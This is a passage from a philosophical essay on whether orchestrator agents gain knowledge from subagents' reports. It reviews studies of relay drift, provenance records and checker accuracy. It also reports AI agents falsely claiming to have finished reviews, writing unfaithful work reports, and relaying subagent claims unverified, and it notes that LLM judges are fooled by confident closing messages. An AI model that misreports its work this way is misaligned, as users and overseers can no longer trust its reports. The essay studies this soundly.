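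In LUCKY GUESS, neither the orchestrator nor the user knows the date, and the user is even further from the failed search. Suppose that another subagent had reported 1964 and the orchestrator had left that date out of its answer. If the orchestrator had beliefs, it might have accepted the second report, which would then have been a doxastic defeater for its belief in 1961. If it has no beliefs, the conflicting date gives it no reason for doubt. The user, who never sees that date, would have a reason to doubt 1961 only if the final answer mentioned the disagreement.

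## What the orchestrator adds from its own information

In most of the cases so far, the hearer has had only the speaker's word to go on. An orchestrator usually has more, including the user's instructions, reports from other subagents and whatever it learned in training. If a hearer's own information can make up for what a speaker lacks, an orchestrator might come to know that a subagent's claim is true even when the subagent was in no position to know it.

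### The twin Susan had never met

Graham and Bachman retell Graham's case of Judy and Trudy, clumsy twins who work in a library. Susan works with Judy and has never heard of Trudy, so she would mistake Trudy for Judy if she saw her. Susan sees Judy knock over a statue while Trudy is shelving books in the next section, in plain sight of Bill, who can tell the twins apart. Bill hears the crash and telephones Susan, who tells him that Judy did it.

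Susan is right that it was Judy, but Trudy had just walked past and could easily have done it. If she had, Susan would still have said it was Judy. Her belief is unsafe, so she doesn't know. Graham thinks Bill does know, because he was looking at Trudy when the statue fell. If Trudy had done it, he would have seen her and wouldn't have believed Susan. This "partial support" counts even if Bill doesn't think about what he saw. Lackey published a similar case in 1999.

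Susan is the only source of the claim, so if Bill knows it on her word, both the necessity principle and the chain principle are false. A defender can answer that Bill also relies on what he sees. Baggio limits the necessity principle to hearers who believe something "solely on the basis" of testimony, so Bill is not a counterexample to that version.

But the word "solely" creates its own problem. Reductionist philosophers think that a hearer always needs independent reasons to trust a speaker. If those reasons count as part of her basis for belief, no hearer ever believes anything solely on testimony, and the principle never applies. Baggio suggests ignoring such general background beliefs. What Bill saw is more specific, so a defender of the principle could still count it, but would then have to accept that a speaker who doesn't know something can provide most of what a hearer needs to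 know it.

An orchestrator can be in Bill's position. Suppose a subagent is asked which bridge the flood of 1953 destroyed. It finds an old newspaper report that the river carried away "the stone bridge", and answers that the Old Bridge fell. That is true, but the town had another stone bridge, Mill Bridge, which the subagent never came across. The report would have read the same if Mill Bridge had fallen instead. The orchestrator can rule that out because the user mentioned at the start that she crossed Mill Bridge the week after the flood. The subagent can't, because it didn't receive that conversation.

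The orchestrator doesn't have to know where the subagent went wrong, just as Bill may have no idea that Susan has never met Trudy. But it must be ready to use its own information. If the user had said that she watched Mill Bridge collapse, the orchestrator would have had to notice the conflict with the report. Bill could hardly have overlooked a woman knocking over a statue in front of him. A passing remark at the start of a long conversation is much easier to miss, and it doesn't help an orchestrator that would have missed it.

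### How a doubtful speaker can raise a hearer's confidence

Jäger and Shackel try to show, without examples like Graham's, that the speaker's knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for the hearer to gain knowledge. They assume that nobody knows a claim unless her credence in it, the probability she gives it, reaches some threshold. The hearer treats the speaker's testimony as evidence and updates her credence using Bayes's theorem.

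The hearer's new credence depends on two ratios. The first, *b*, is her odds against the claim before the speaker says anything, meaning the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true. If *b* is 1, she is undecided, and if it is above 1, she doubts the claim. The second, the evidence ratio, is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were false divided by the chance if it were true. The hearer's new credence is 1 / (1 + *b* × evidence ratio).

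To find the evidence ratio, Jäger and Shackel take the speaker's own credence, *q*, as a measure of her reliability. She would make the claim with probability *q* if it were true and 1 − *q* if it were false, so the evidence ratio is (1 − *q*)/*q*. The hearer then ends at

*q* / (*q* + *b* − *qb*).

A hearer who starts out undecided ends with exactly the speaker's credence, *q*. Together, the necessity and sufficiency principles imply that the hearer reaches the threshold if and only if the speaker does. This can fail when the hearer already leans one way.

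In their example, the threshold is 4/5, the speaker's credence is 3/5 and *b* is 3/8. The hearer starts at 8/11, or about 0.73, so neither meets the threshold. After the testimony, the hearer's credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.375 − 0.225), which is exactly 0.8, the threshold. Suppose the hearer considers 55 claims of this sort and expects 40 to be true and 15 false. The speaker would make 24 of the true claims (60%) and 6 of the false ones (40%), so 24 of the 30 claims the hearer is told would be true, or 4/5.

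The hearer can also end up below the threshold when the speaker is above it. If *b* is 5, the hearer starts at 1/6 and reaches 4/5 only if the evidence ratio is at most 1/20. The speaker's credence must then be at least 20/21 (about 0.95). A speaker at 0.9 is above the threshold and may know the claim, but her testimony raises this hearer only to 0.64. Jäger and Shackel argue that such a hearer need not have a defeater. Laypeople usually have no defeater for the claim that glass is mostly empty space, but they think it improbable because glass seems solid.

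This counts against the principle that a speaker who knows a claim always puts the hearer in a position to know it. It doesn't count against the sufficiency principle as defined earlier, because that principle covers only hearers who believe the claim, and someone whose credence is 0.64 presumably doesn't believe it yet.

### What a credence threshold leaves out

Jäger and Shackel assume that the speaker is honest, and that the hearer learns how confident she is and treats that confidence as her chance of being right. They also assume that the speaker is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, that speaker and hearer share one threshold, and that every other condition for knowledge is met. They defend these simplifications by arguing that a counterexample needs only some cases in which the assumptions hold.

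Their argument against necessity relies heavily on assuming that the other conditions are met. A speaker who is right 60% of the time seems a poor source of knowledge, and safety explains why. She would have made the claim in 40% of the cases in which it was false, and the hearer would have believed her just as firmly. A high credence isn't enough for knowledge either. Many philosophers deny that someone knows her lottery ticket has lost before she hears the result, although her credence may be far above 0.8. The calculation therefore shows that a hearer can cross the threshold when the speaker hasn't, but not that the hearer then knows the claim.

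The Judy and Trudy case shows how the missing condition could be met. Susan can't tell the twins apart, but she is excellent at ruling out everyone else in the library. Bill can rule out Trudy, so his information removes the one error Susan is prone to. A single figure for a speaker's reliability averages over all her errors, so it can't show whether the hearer can catch the ones that matter.

A speaker's credence also depends on the opinion she started with, but the formula in the 60% example treats it as a measure of her evidence alone. This is right only if she started undecided. If she started at 8/11, like the hearer, and came down to 3/5, her evidence counted against the claim. A hearer who knew this should also come down to 3/5 instead of rising to 4/5.

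The argument can still work with different numbers. If the hearer starts at 0.70, and the speaker starts undecided and reaches 0.75 on separate evidence, the hearer ends at 0.875. But the difficulty matters for agents because an orchestrator and a subagent may be instances of the same model. They are then likely to start with much the same opinions, so part of the subagent's confidence may only repeat what the orchestrator already thought.

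The argument against necessity also requires the threshold for knowledge to be a credence below 1. If the threshold is 1, as some philosophers hold, then on the formula a speaker who isn't certain can never make an uncertain hearer certain. Jäger and Shackel acknowledge that thresholds below 1 have a known problem, because someone can reach the threshold for each of two claims but not for both together. In JOINED PIECES, if the orchestrator gives each report about Mill Lane a credence of 0.8 and the two are independent, it should have a credence of only 0.64 that both are true.

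### When the message passes through another model

The formula also works for a speaker without beliefs. Jäger and Shackel apply it to the creationist teacher, who has low credence in the theory of evolution, by using the hearer's view of how reliably she reports the science. A subagent's rate of correct reports can be used in the same way.

The figures in this example don't come from their paper. Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.25, so *b* is 3. A subagent investigates and is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If the user reads the subagent's answer that the claim is true, her credence rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 3 × 0.05), or about 0.86.

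Now suppose the orchestrator relays the answer but reverses it 5% of the time. The user gets the right answer if both steps go well or both go wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Her credence then rises only to 0.76, below a threshold of 0.8. Of 4,000 such claims, 1,000 would be true. The user would be told that 905 of those were true, but she would also be told that 285 of the 3,000 false claims were true.

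If the orchestrator can have beliefs and started with the same doubts as the user, the subagent's report brings its confidence to 0.86. The orchestrator could then be above the threshold while the user is still below it. A user who starts with more confidence can reach the threshold through a longer relay, as the table shows for two starting points.

| Models the message passes through | Accuracy of the message | User who starts at 0.25 | User who starts at 0.40 |
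|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The user must also know how many models the message passed through and how often they err. If she thinks she is reading the subagent's own words, she will be 86% confident in claims that are true only 76% of the time. The illustration also assumes that errors are independent and that a relay either preserves an answer or reverses it. A real relay might drop a qualification or change a figure, and we can only learn how often that happens by measuring it.

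### Conclusions from false reports

Orchestrators also draw conclusions from reports, and some of those reports will be false. Under the principle of counter-closure, someone who knows a conclusion solely by competent inference from a premise must also know the premise. Baggio treats the necessity principle as its counterpart for testimony.

Ted Warfield's Fancy Watch case is a well-known challenge to counter-closure. He has a 7 p.m. meeting and looks carefully at his expensive watch, which he trusts completely. He concludes that it is exactly 2:58 and that he is therefore not late. It is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, but he seems to know that he isn't late.

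In a case adapted from Keith Lehrer, by contrast, you see your classmate Nogot driving a Ford, and he says it is his. You conclude that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does. You know nothing about Havit's car, so your conclusion is true but isn't knowledge.

According to Baggio, the cases differ in what reason you would still have for your conclusion if you discovered the error. If Warfield learned that it wasn't exactly 2:58, he could still believe that it was about 2:58, which is true and shows that he isn't late. If you learned that Nogot didn't own a Ford, you would have no reason left to think that anyone in the class did.

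Both patterns can occur in the research on the flood. Suppose a subagent's program misses two days and reports that the river was over the mark on 210 days instead of 212. If the orchestrator concludes that the river was over the mark on more than 100 days, the case resembles Fancy Watch. Now suppose the subagent looking for the school reports that it stood on Mill Lane, when it stood on Church Street, and the flood destroyed both streets. The orchestrator's conclusion that the flood destroyed the school is true, but it would have no support if the mistake were discovered. This case resembles the Ford case.

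Bernecker (2022) argues that closeness to the truth can't explain why Warfield's false premise is harmless. If Warfield's watch had stopped at 2:58 the day before and he happened to look at it at 2:57, his premise would be just as close to the truth, but he wouldn't know that he wasn't late. His fallback belief that it was about 2:58 would also still be true, so its truth can't explain the difference either. Baggio requires that he be able to reach the fallback belief competently, which may exclude the stopped watch, but then the explanation depends on how he reached the belief and not just on its being available.

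Some philosophers keep counter-closure by denying that the subject gains knowledge from the false premise. *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* argues that in such cases the subject either lacks the knowledge or bases it on a related true belief. Ball and Blome-Tillmann similarly hold that people infer these conclusions from other premises they know tacitly. Baggio objects that if the time had been exactly 2:58, Warfield would have relied on his belief about the exact time. It is odd to suppose that his reasoning changes because the watch is a minute fast, when nothing in his mind is different.

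Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, avoid this objection. Suppose a woman counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that there are fewer than 100. On their account, she reasons from her knowledge that she counted 53 and that her counts in such conditions are off by no more than about five. Both premises would still be true if her count had been exact. If she doesn't know how accurate her counts are, she doesn't know that there are fewer than 100 people.

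On this view, an orchestrator must know roughly how far off the subagent's figures might be. A summary that contains only "210 days" doesn't include that information, and it would be risky to assume the margin of error typical of human counting. People who miscount a room usually miss by a few, whereas a program that reads the wrong column can be wrong by any amount. If knowledge requires only safety, the orchestrator could know that the total was over 100 without knowing the margin, as long as the program couldn't easily have made an error large enough to make that false, but it still couldn't say why it should be trusted.

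In Peter Klein's Santa Claus case, Virginia's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and she infers that there will be presents on Christmas morning. Her parents know that her premise is false, but she seems to know the conclusion. Hofmann and Kohl reply that she can rely on having found presents in earlier years. That doesn't explain her knowledge if this is the first Christmas she is old enough to understand. She still seems to know, presumably because her parents wouldn't tell the story unless they meant to buy presents. In that case her parents know the conclusion, although they never explicitly told it to her.

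These cases weaken the necessity principle less than they weaken counter-closure. Warfield's conclusion that he isn't late would still be true if he had the time wrong by up to about four hours. A hearer who takes a speaker's word has no such margin, because she believes exactly what the speaker said. An orchestrator that receives the wrong figure of 210 may still come to know that the river was over the mark on more than 100 days, but it can't know that the total was 210.

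## Whether relayed reports are reliable enough

If Lackey and Graham are right that testimony gives knowledge through a reliable channel, an unreliable channel can keep a hearer from learning even when the speaker knows. Several philosophers have described such failures, and researchers have begun to measure how reliable agents' reports are.

### Speakers who know and still fail

In an example by Fred Dretske, which Graham and Bachman retell, George can always recognise a Medoc by its taste, and he knows that Medoc is a Bordeaux. He can also recognise a Chianti, but he counts it as a Bordeaux because he vaguely thinks that Tuscany is a region of southern Bordeaux. He drinks a Medoc at a dinner party and tells a friend the next day that he had a Bordeaux. George knows that he had a Bordeaux, just as someone can know that Vermont is in New England while wrongly thinking that New York is too.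 But according to Dretske, the friend does not come to know it, because George would have said the same after drinking a Chianti.

A subagent could make George's mistake about its sources. Suppose it reports that a flood height comes from the national river survey. It always recognises the survey's own tables, but it also mistakes the tables in the town's newspaper for the survey's. This time the height did come from the survey. If subagents can know things, this one knows where the height came from, but the orchestrator would have received the same sentence if the height had come from the newspaper. Comparing this report with the survey wouldn't reveal the problem, because this report is correct. How much the problem matters depends on how easily the subagent could have read the newspaper instead, just as George's mistake matters little if his host never serves Italian wine.

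Graham and Bachman distinguish Lackey's Almost a Liar, the earlier case of Jill and the orca, from a version by Stephen Wright. Lackey's Jill speaks because of what she saw, though her whale-watching business would have led her to say the same thing if she had seen nothing. Wright's speaker also knows what she says, but she says it only because being believed is in her interest. This matters to Wright because he holds that a speaker passes on her grounds only if she speaks because of them. In both versions, the hearer is poorly placed to form a safe belief.

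A subagent might read all forty files of council minutes and report that it has read them all. If it would have reported the same thing after reading only thirty, the orchestrator hasn't learned that the review was complete. The subagent resembles Lackey's Jill if it based that claim on its record of the files it opened, and Wright's speaker if it made the claim because its training had rewarded reports that sound finished.

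In the earlier case A Lucky Choice, the speaker is faultless, but Pierre only happened to ask the one reliable passer-by for directions. Similarly, suppose a system sends each question to whichever of five models is free, and only one of them checks its sources. The question about the flood wall happens to go to that model, which finds the date in the town's records, whereas any of the others would have guessed.

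Graham's similar example, Assassination, shows how a system could avoid this. The army orders every reporter in a small country to announce the president's assassination, whether or not it happens. Only Adler refuses. He witnesses the real assassination and reports it, and a passer-by happens to pick his newspaper from the stand. Graham denies that the passer-by learns of the assassination, but he treats a reader who would only ever have read Adler as a different case. A system that always sends questions about dates to its careful model would be like that reader, even if the other four models remained as careless.

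### A checker who would have objected

In Goldberg's milk case, Frank seems to make up for Mary's unreliable statement, because he would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. As Horvath describes it, Goldberg's general claim is that a hearer can safely rely on an unsafe statement. Graham and Bachman think that once Frank has had his chance to object and has kept quiet, Mary and her son Sonny both know that there is milk.

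An unchecked report could therefore become safe because a checker was standing by, but only if the checker is like Frank. Frank knows whether there is milk, hears what Mary says, and would speak up if she were wrong, and Sonny would listen to him.

Many automatic checkers lack the first of these advantages. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with what the computer system they worked on recorded. Language-model judges often miss false claims because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. A judge like this wouldn't flag the report whether or not the carton was empty, so the lack of a flag doesn't make the report any safer to rely on.

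Checkers do better when they have access to the evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of what the agent did. On 419 real reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The detector also had guidance on what to look for, based on a study of earlier false reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

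Some made-up figures show how much a checker's skill matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are false and the checker never objects to a true one. If it catches 90 of the false reports, 10 of the 910 that pass are false, or 1.1%. If it catches only 20, 80 of the 980 that pass are false, or 8.2%, which is only slightly better than the 10% with no checker.

Sonny can benefit from Frank's presence without knowing why Frank is there. But an orchestrator needs to know that a checker examined a claim before treating the checker's silence as evidence, because a checker that never examined the claim would also be silent.

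### A claim passes through five models

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how relaying alone affects a claim. They used statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each statement passed through five agents in sequence. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and was told to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none of them had any evidence to check it against.

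The five models were small and available for anyone to download: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. In one arrangement, the same model did all five stages, and Cao and Dou pooled the results for the five models. In the other arrangement, each model did one stage, in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times.

They compared each output with the original claim, using a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The program first tests for contradiction. An output is equivalent to the original if each follows from the other, expanded if only the original follows from the output, contracted if only the output follows from the original, and drifted or lost if neither follows. They also split each output into small factual statements and measured the share that the original claim didn't support.

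The table gives percentages of outputs, except in the last row, which gives the average share of unsupported statements in an output.

| | Same model, stage 1 | Same model, stage 5 | Same model, stage 5, with provenance | Mixed models, stage 1 | Mixed models, stage 5 | Mixed models, stage 5, with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 74.73 | 62.67 | 96.95 | 93.53 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
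| Expanded | 9.99 | 14.67 | 0.49 | 3.47 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
| Contracted | 3.03 | 3.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicted | 9.99 | 11.37 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Drifted or lost | 2.27 | 7.43 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 12.33 | 1.40 |
| Unsupported share | 0.207 | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

When the same model did every stage, the first relay caused most of the loss, leaving about a quarter of the claims no longer equivalent to the original. The next four relays lowered the share of equivalent claims by another 5.8, 3.1, 1.9 and 1.3 points. The earlier calculation of a user's confidence assumed that every relay had the same error rate, but here the losses shrank with each relay, perhaps because a model tends not to change its own wording.

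The mixed arrangement did much worse, and most of the loss came when Mistral took over from Llama and the share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Because the order of the models never changed, Cao and Dou can't tell whether Mistral was a poor relay or had received text that was already hard to summarise. Either way, a hearer learns little from the number of relays unless she also knows which models relayed the report.

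These figures measure whether a claim survives, not whether it is true, so a guess that reaches the fifth agent word for word counts as equivalent. The study still matters to the chain principle, which requires someone earlier in the chain to know the same claim that the hearer ends up believing. If a hydrologist's sentence changes on the way, the orchestrator may read a claim that the hydrologist never knew. The agents in this study had unsupported claims and a misleading instruction, so a system that relays well-sourced sentences might change fewer of them.

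### What the provenance record changed

Provenance is a record of where a claim came from and what anyone did to check it. In the other half of the experiment, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return both the claim and this record in a structured format. The agents still received no new evidence.

With the record, 96.95% of final outputs were equivalent to the original when one model did all the stages, and 95.73% were in the mixed arrangement. The unsupported share fell by more than 90% in both arrangements.

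The record itself was less stable. When the same model ran every stage, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs at each stage kept the record complete. In the mixed arrangement, Mistral kept it complete in only 64.60% of cases, and Granite, at the next stage, in 99.93%. Granite's higher score doesn't show that it restored what was lost, because the test compares each output only with the record that agent received, and an agent can pass by copying a damaged record. Cao and Dou didn't measure how many records stayed complete through all five stages. If the failures in the same-model arrangement were independent, about 60% would have, but the figure would be higher if the same model or the same claims kept failing.

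It's unclear how much of the improvement came from provenance, because the framework also changed the task. An agent filling in a field for the claim can copy it, whereas an agent writing a summary will rephrase it. In the first three mixed stages, the measured change in meaning was 0.000, which suggests the models were copying almost word for word. Cao and Dou leave it to future work to separate the effects of the framework's parts. A subagent that has to reduce 50,000 tokens to 1,500 can't copy everything, so it may gain much less.

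The record could still help with LUCKY GUESS. The guessed year of 1961 would reach the orchestrator intact but labeled as unsupported, and the label would be a defeater. The experiment didn't test whether a model at the end of the chain would take the label into account.

### What a summary leaves out

Agents usually pass on much more than one sentence. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) uses 56 small text games with hidden rules to test how much of what an agent has learned survives in a short note. In one game, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show where to set the dials. An agent that knows nothing about the game almost always fails, but one that has read a statement of the rules, at most 300 characters long, nearly always succeeds.

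Liu tested six models, each as a single agent that played eight rounds with full memory and as a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before. All six models did worse in the chain. In the last four rounds, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 points out of 5 with full memory, 3.77 in the chain, and 1.96 with no information. After eight rounds, the chains performed about as well as a single agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 rounds, depending on the model.

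Two further versions of the chain show that most of the loss came from summarising summaries. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the single agent scored 4.24. Fresh agents that each received the complete record of earlier rounds scored 4.29, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. Agents that received only a 300-character note scored 3.47 when the note's writer had read the complete record, and 1.65 when each writer had seen only the previous note and its own round. Compressing the record once therefore lowered the score by about 0.8 points, and summarising summaries lowered it by another 1.8, or 70% of the total loss.

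A subagent that reports directly to an orchestrator compresses its material only once, so the smaller loss applies. The larger loss is a risk when the orchestrator keeps a running summary and updates it with each new report.

Liu also checked the notes against the rules and found that the chains preserved conclusions well but were poor at reaching new ones. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. When a note left a rule out, the next one added it only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, and the next note repeated them in 60% of cases and corrected them in 16%.

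Liu's results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which sounds like the necessity principle. An agent can't state a rule it hasn't worked out, but it can pass on observations it doesn't understand. Notes of 1,500 characters, which have room for observations, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the hard games from 1.65 to 3.83. Instructions to organise a short note differently had little effect. A successor that works out the rule from its predecessors' observations learns something none of them knew, but it does so by reasoning from evidence, and nobody disputes that people can generate knowledge that way.

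Summaries can also keep a claim and lose its qualifications. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents handoffs from an agent that had correctly identified something that had to happen before work could continue. Every requirement survived when the handoff stated it directly, but in a summary or plan it often became a caveat that the next agent could mention and ignore. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes the same pattern with private information, where summaries kept the facts but dropped phrases such as "for the scheduler only".

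Both papers are about what agents are allowed to do, not how good their evidence is. But an agent relaying a flood height can just as easily drop a phrase such as "estimated from marks on a wall". An orchestrator that receives only the figure has no way of knowing that anyone doubted it.

### When an orchestrator accepts a false report

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested whether a strong model catches the errors of a weaker one that works for it. They wrote 180 short fictional facts, each with a question with two possible answers. The agents had to find the answers in a collection of files, which always included both the correct record and a false one with signs that a careful reader could notice.

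When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself in Claude Code, it gave the false answer to 1 of the 180 questions. When it had to rely on a subagent running the weaker Haiku 4.5, it gave the false answer to 20 questions with one kind of false record in the files and 75 with another. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on its own and 44 when it relied on the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Delegation alone didn't cause the errors, since there was at most one in 180 when the subagents were as strong as the orchestrator, and none when the files contained no false record.

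The results varied greatly with the false record used. Some records deceived the strong model nearly every time even when it read the files itself, so delegation could do little further harm. Delegation did the most damage when a careful reader would have caught the error and the subagent didn't.

In Claude Code, the researchers could see what the subagents had reported. With the more damaging kind of false record, Opus 5 noted the warning signs in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned them in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 54 of the 84 cases where the report omitted the signs, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included them. With the less damaging kind of record, there was no clear link between omitting the signs and accepting the claim, so the omission is only part of the explanation.

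Those 21 cases resemble one of Lackey's examples, in which Bill trusts Sue so compulsively that he would believe her whatever the evidence against her claims. Lackey denies that he learns from her, even when she knows that what she says is true and he has no reason to doubt her. Graham and Bachman reply that defenders of the sufficiency principle already exclude irrational trust. An orchestrator that accepts a claim despite the warning it was given is in a worse position than Bill, because the warning is a defeater and Bill has none.

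Whether a message persuades a model depends on its source as well as its content. Identical false text persuaded models in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in 18 of 39 when it came from another agent of equal standing. Wang and Mannby also suggest that delegation removes the opportunity to check. Opus 5 took about half as many steps when it delegated, but the experiment's design limited what it could do, so the step count doesn't show that it would have checked if it could.

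### Claims of finished work

Subagents also report on their own work, and an orchestrator usually can't tell whether those reports are true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files the agents had opened. The five tasks included checking mathematical proofs and auditing a billing service for security problems. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else, and every set was small enough to fit in each model's input.

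Twelve models made 1,140 attempts to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of attempts the agent left at least one file unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler sets of files hadn't reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring them led agents to cover every file more often, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model, and this rate rose in the Claude models. The measure counts files that any agent had read, so it doesn't show whether the orchestrator invented the claim of completeness or repeated a subagent's. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, which Smyth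 and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Reports from everyday work are also often wrong or unsupported. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one conversation, an agent said its change would create missing database tables, but its code discarded every instruction to create them, and the developer found out only by restarting the server. In a separate collection of claims that agents had later withdrawn or corrected, 69.3% overstated how far the work had succeeded.

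The 37.24% figure covers claims that went beyond the agent's evidence as well as false claims. An agent may be right when it says an untested fix works, and its claim then resembles the guessed date in LUCKY GUESS. The figure is also a percentage of reports, not of claims. If every report made ten independent claims, an error rate of about 4.5% per claim would produce it.

Advani finds that false claims of success are common among failures too. On AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in personal apps, they account for 75.8% of the failures of systems that explicitly announce when they have finished. An orchestrator can't tell from this figure how often an announcement of success is false, because that also depends on how often the agents succeed.

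### Putting separate pieces together

JOINED PIECES assumed that the subagents would report the two facts about Mill Lane that the orchestrator needed. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether groups of models pool facts that different members hold. They adapted a method from social psychology in which everyone in a group has some facts that point to a wrong answer, and each member also has facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by pooling the facts that members hold individually.

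In one task, four agents choose where a town should evacuate to. They all know that the options are a bridge, a tunnel and a hill, and each also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is the hill, but no agent has enough information to see why on its own.

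Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. On three tasks that people also did, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts, so the difficulty isn't unique to models.

The agents mostly failed to mention the facts that only they knew. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time. When the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts at the start, accuracy rose to 92.6%. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised accuracy only to 24.1%, since a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned. Accuracy reached 80% with a simple procedure in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might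 be wrong.

Li and colleagues used models that are now old and chose tasks in which the shared facts are misleading. Their agents also talked as equals, while subagents report to an orchestrator that may know what it is looking for. That should help with the school on Mill Lane, if the orchestrator asks one subagent where the school stood. But a subagent asked only about flood damage may learn where the school was and leave it out, because it doesn't know that another subagent has the other half of the answer.

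### From an average to one report

Averages like these show how much confidence a report deserves when nothing else is known about it. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, 409 reports contained a false claim of completeness, and 366 reviews covered every file. Even if all 366 had been reported as complete, only 47% of the claims of completeness would have been true. An orchestrator that received such a claim from an unknown agent on a similar task should therefore be less than 50% confident in it.

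But any report belongs to many groups with different averages. Calculated separately for each model, the upper limit is 69% for Grok 4.6 and 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never covered every file. Proof reviews and security audits would have other limits. The same problem came up with the box of thermometers and with the mechanic who was right about cars and wrong about directions. More data doesn't solve it, because someone still has to choose the group.

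The agents were also much more reliable about some things than others. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Their reports of defects depended on the evidence far more than their claims to have finished did. A single reliability figure for a subagent would hide this difference, and an orchestrator might reasonably believe a subagent's report of a defect but doubt its claim to have finished.

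Errors also don't consistently fall on the same facts. In Wang and Mannby's experiment with the less damaging false record, Haiku alone was wrong about 22 facts and the system that relied on it was wrong about 20, but only 5 facts were wrong in both cases. So the system getting a fact right was weak evidence that it would get it right again.

But whether a report is safe depends on how easily that particular report could have been false, given how it was produced, and average accuracy doesn't measure this. As with the lottery ticket, a belief can be almost certain to be true and still not be knowledge. A count from a sound program can also be safe even if the subagent that ran it is often wrong about other things.

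Even perfect reliability wouldn't settle whether a speaker has to know something for a listener to learn it from the speaker's word. If subagents' counts were always right, Lackey and Graham could say that the orchestrator learns the count of 212 from the subagent's word. A defender of the transmission view could accept the same data and say that the orchestrator knows the count only if it has found the reports to be reliable evidence, as it might with a gauge.

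Low average reliability can still prevent the orchestrator from knowing something it would otherwise have known. If it learns that subagents like its own are right less than half the time when they claim to have checked everything, it has reason to doubt the next such claim, even if the subagent making it did read every file.

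## Whether a subagent should assert or only attribute

Knowing how often subagents overstate their work doesn't make them more reliable, but an orchestrator can ask them to word their reports differently. A subagent that hasn't checked a claim can state it flatly ("The flood crested at 4.2 metres"), attribute it to its source ("A page by a hydrologist who measured the flood gives 4.2 metres"), or admit that it didn't check ("4.2 metres, but I did not check this").

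### What each wording lets the orchestrator know

Under the chain principle, the subagent's flat assertion in COPIED CLAIM can give the orchestrator knowledge of the height, because the hydrologist knew it. Under the necessity principle, the subagent must know it too. For Lackey and Graham, the orchestrator's knowledge depends on whether the subagent might as easily have copied a wrong height.

A subagent needs to know less to attribute a claim than to assert it. It has just read the page, so if models can know anything, it knows what the page says, and the orchestrator can learn that from it even under the necessity principle. The orchestrator then has to decide what to believe about the river. It can take the hydrologist's word, which also satisfies the necessity principle because she knew the height, or it can treat the page as evidence and judge how good that evidence is. If the figure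 had come from a content farm, the orchestrator would have had a chance to notice. This works only if the attribution is specific, since "one source gives 4.2 metres" is hardly better than asserting the figure without a source.

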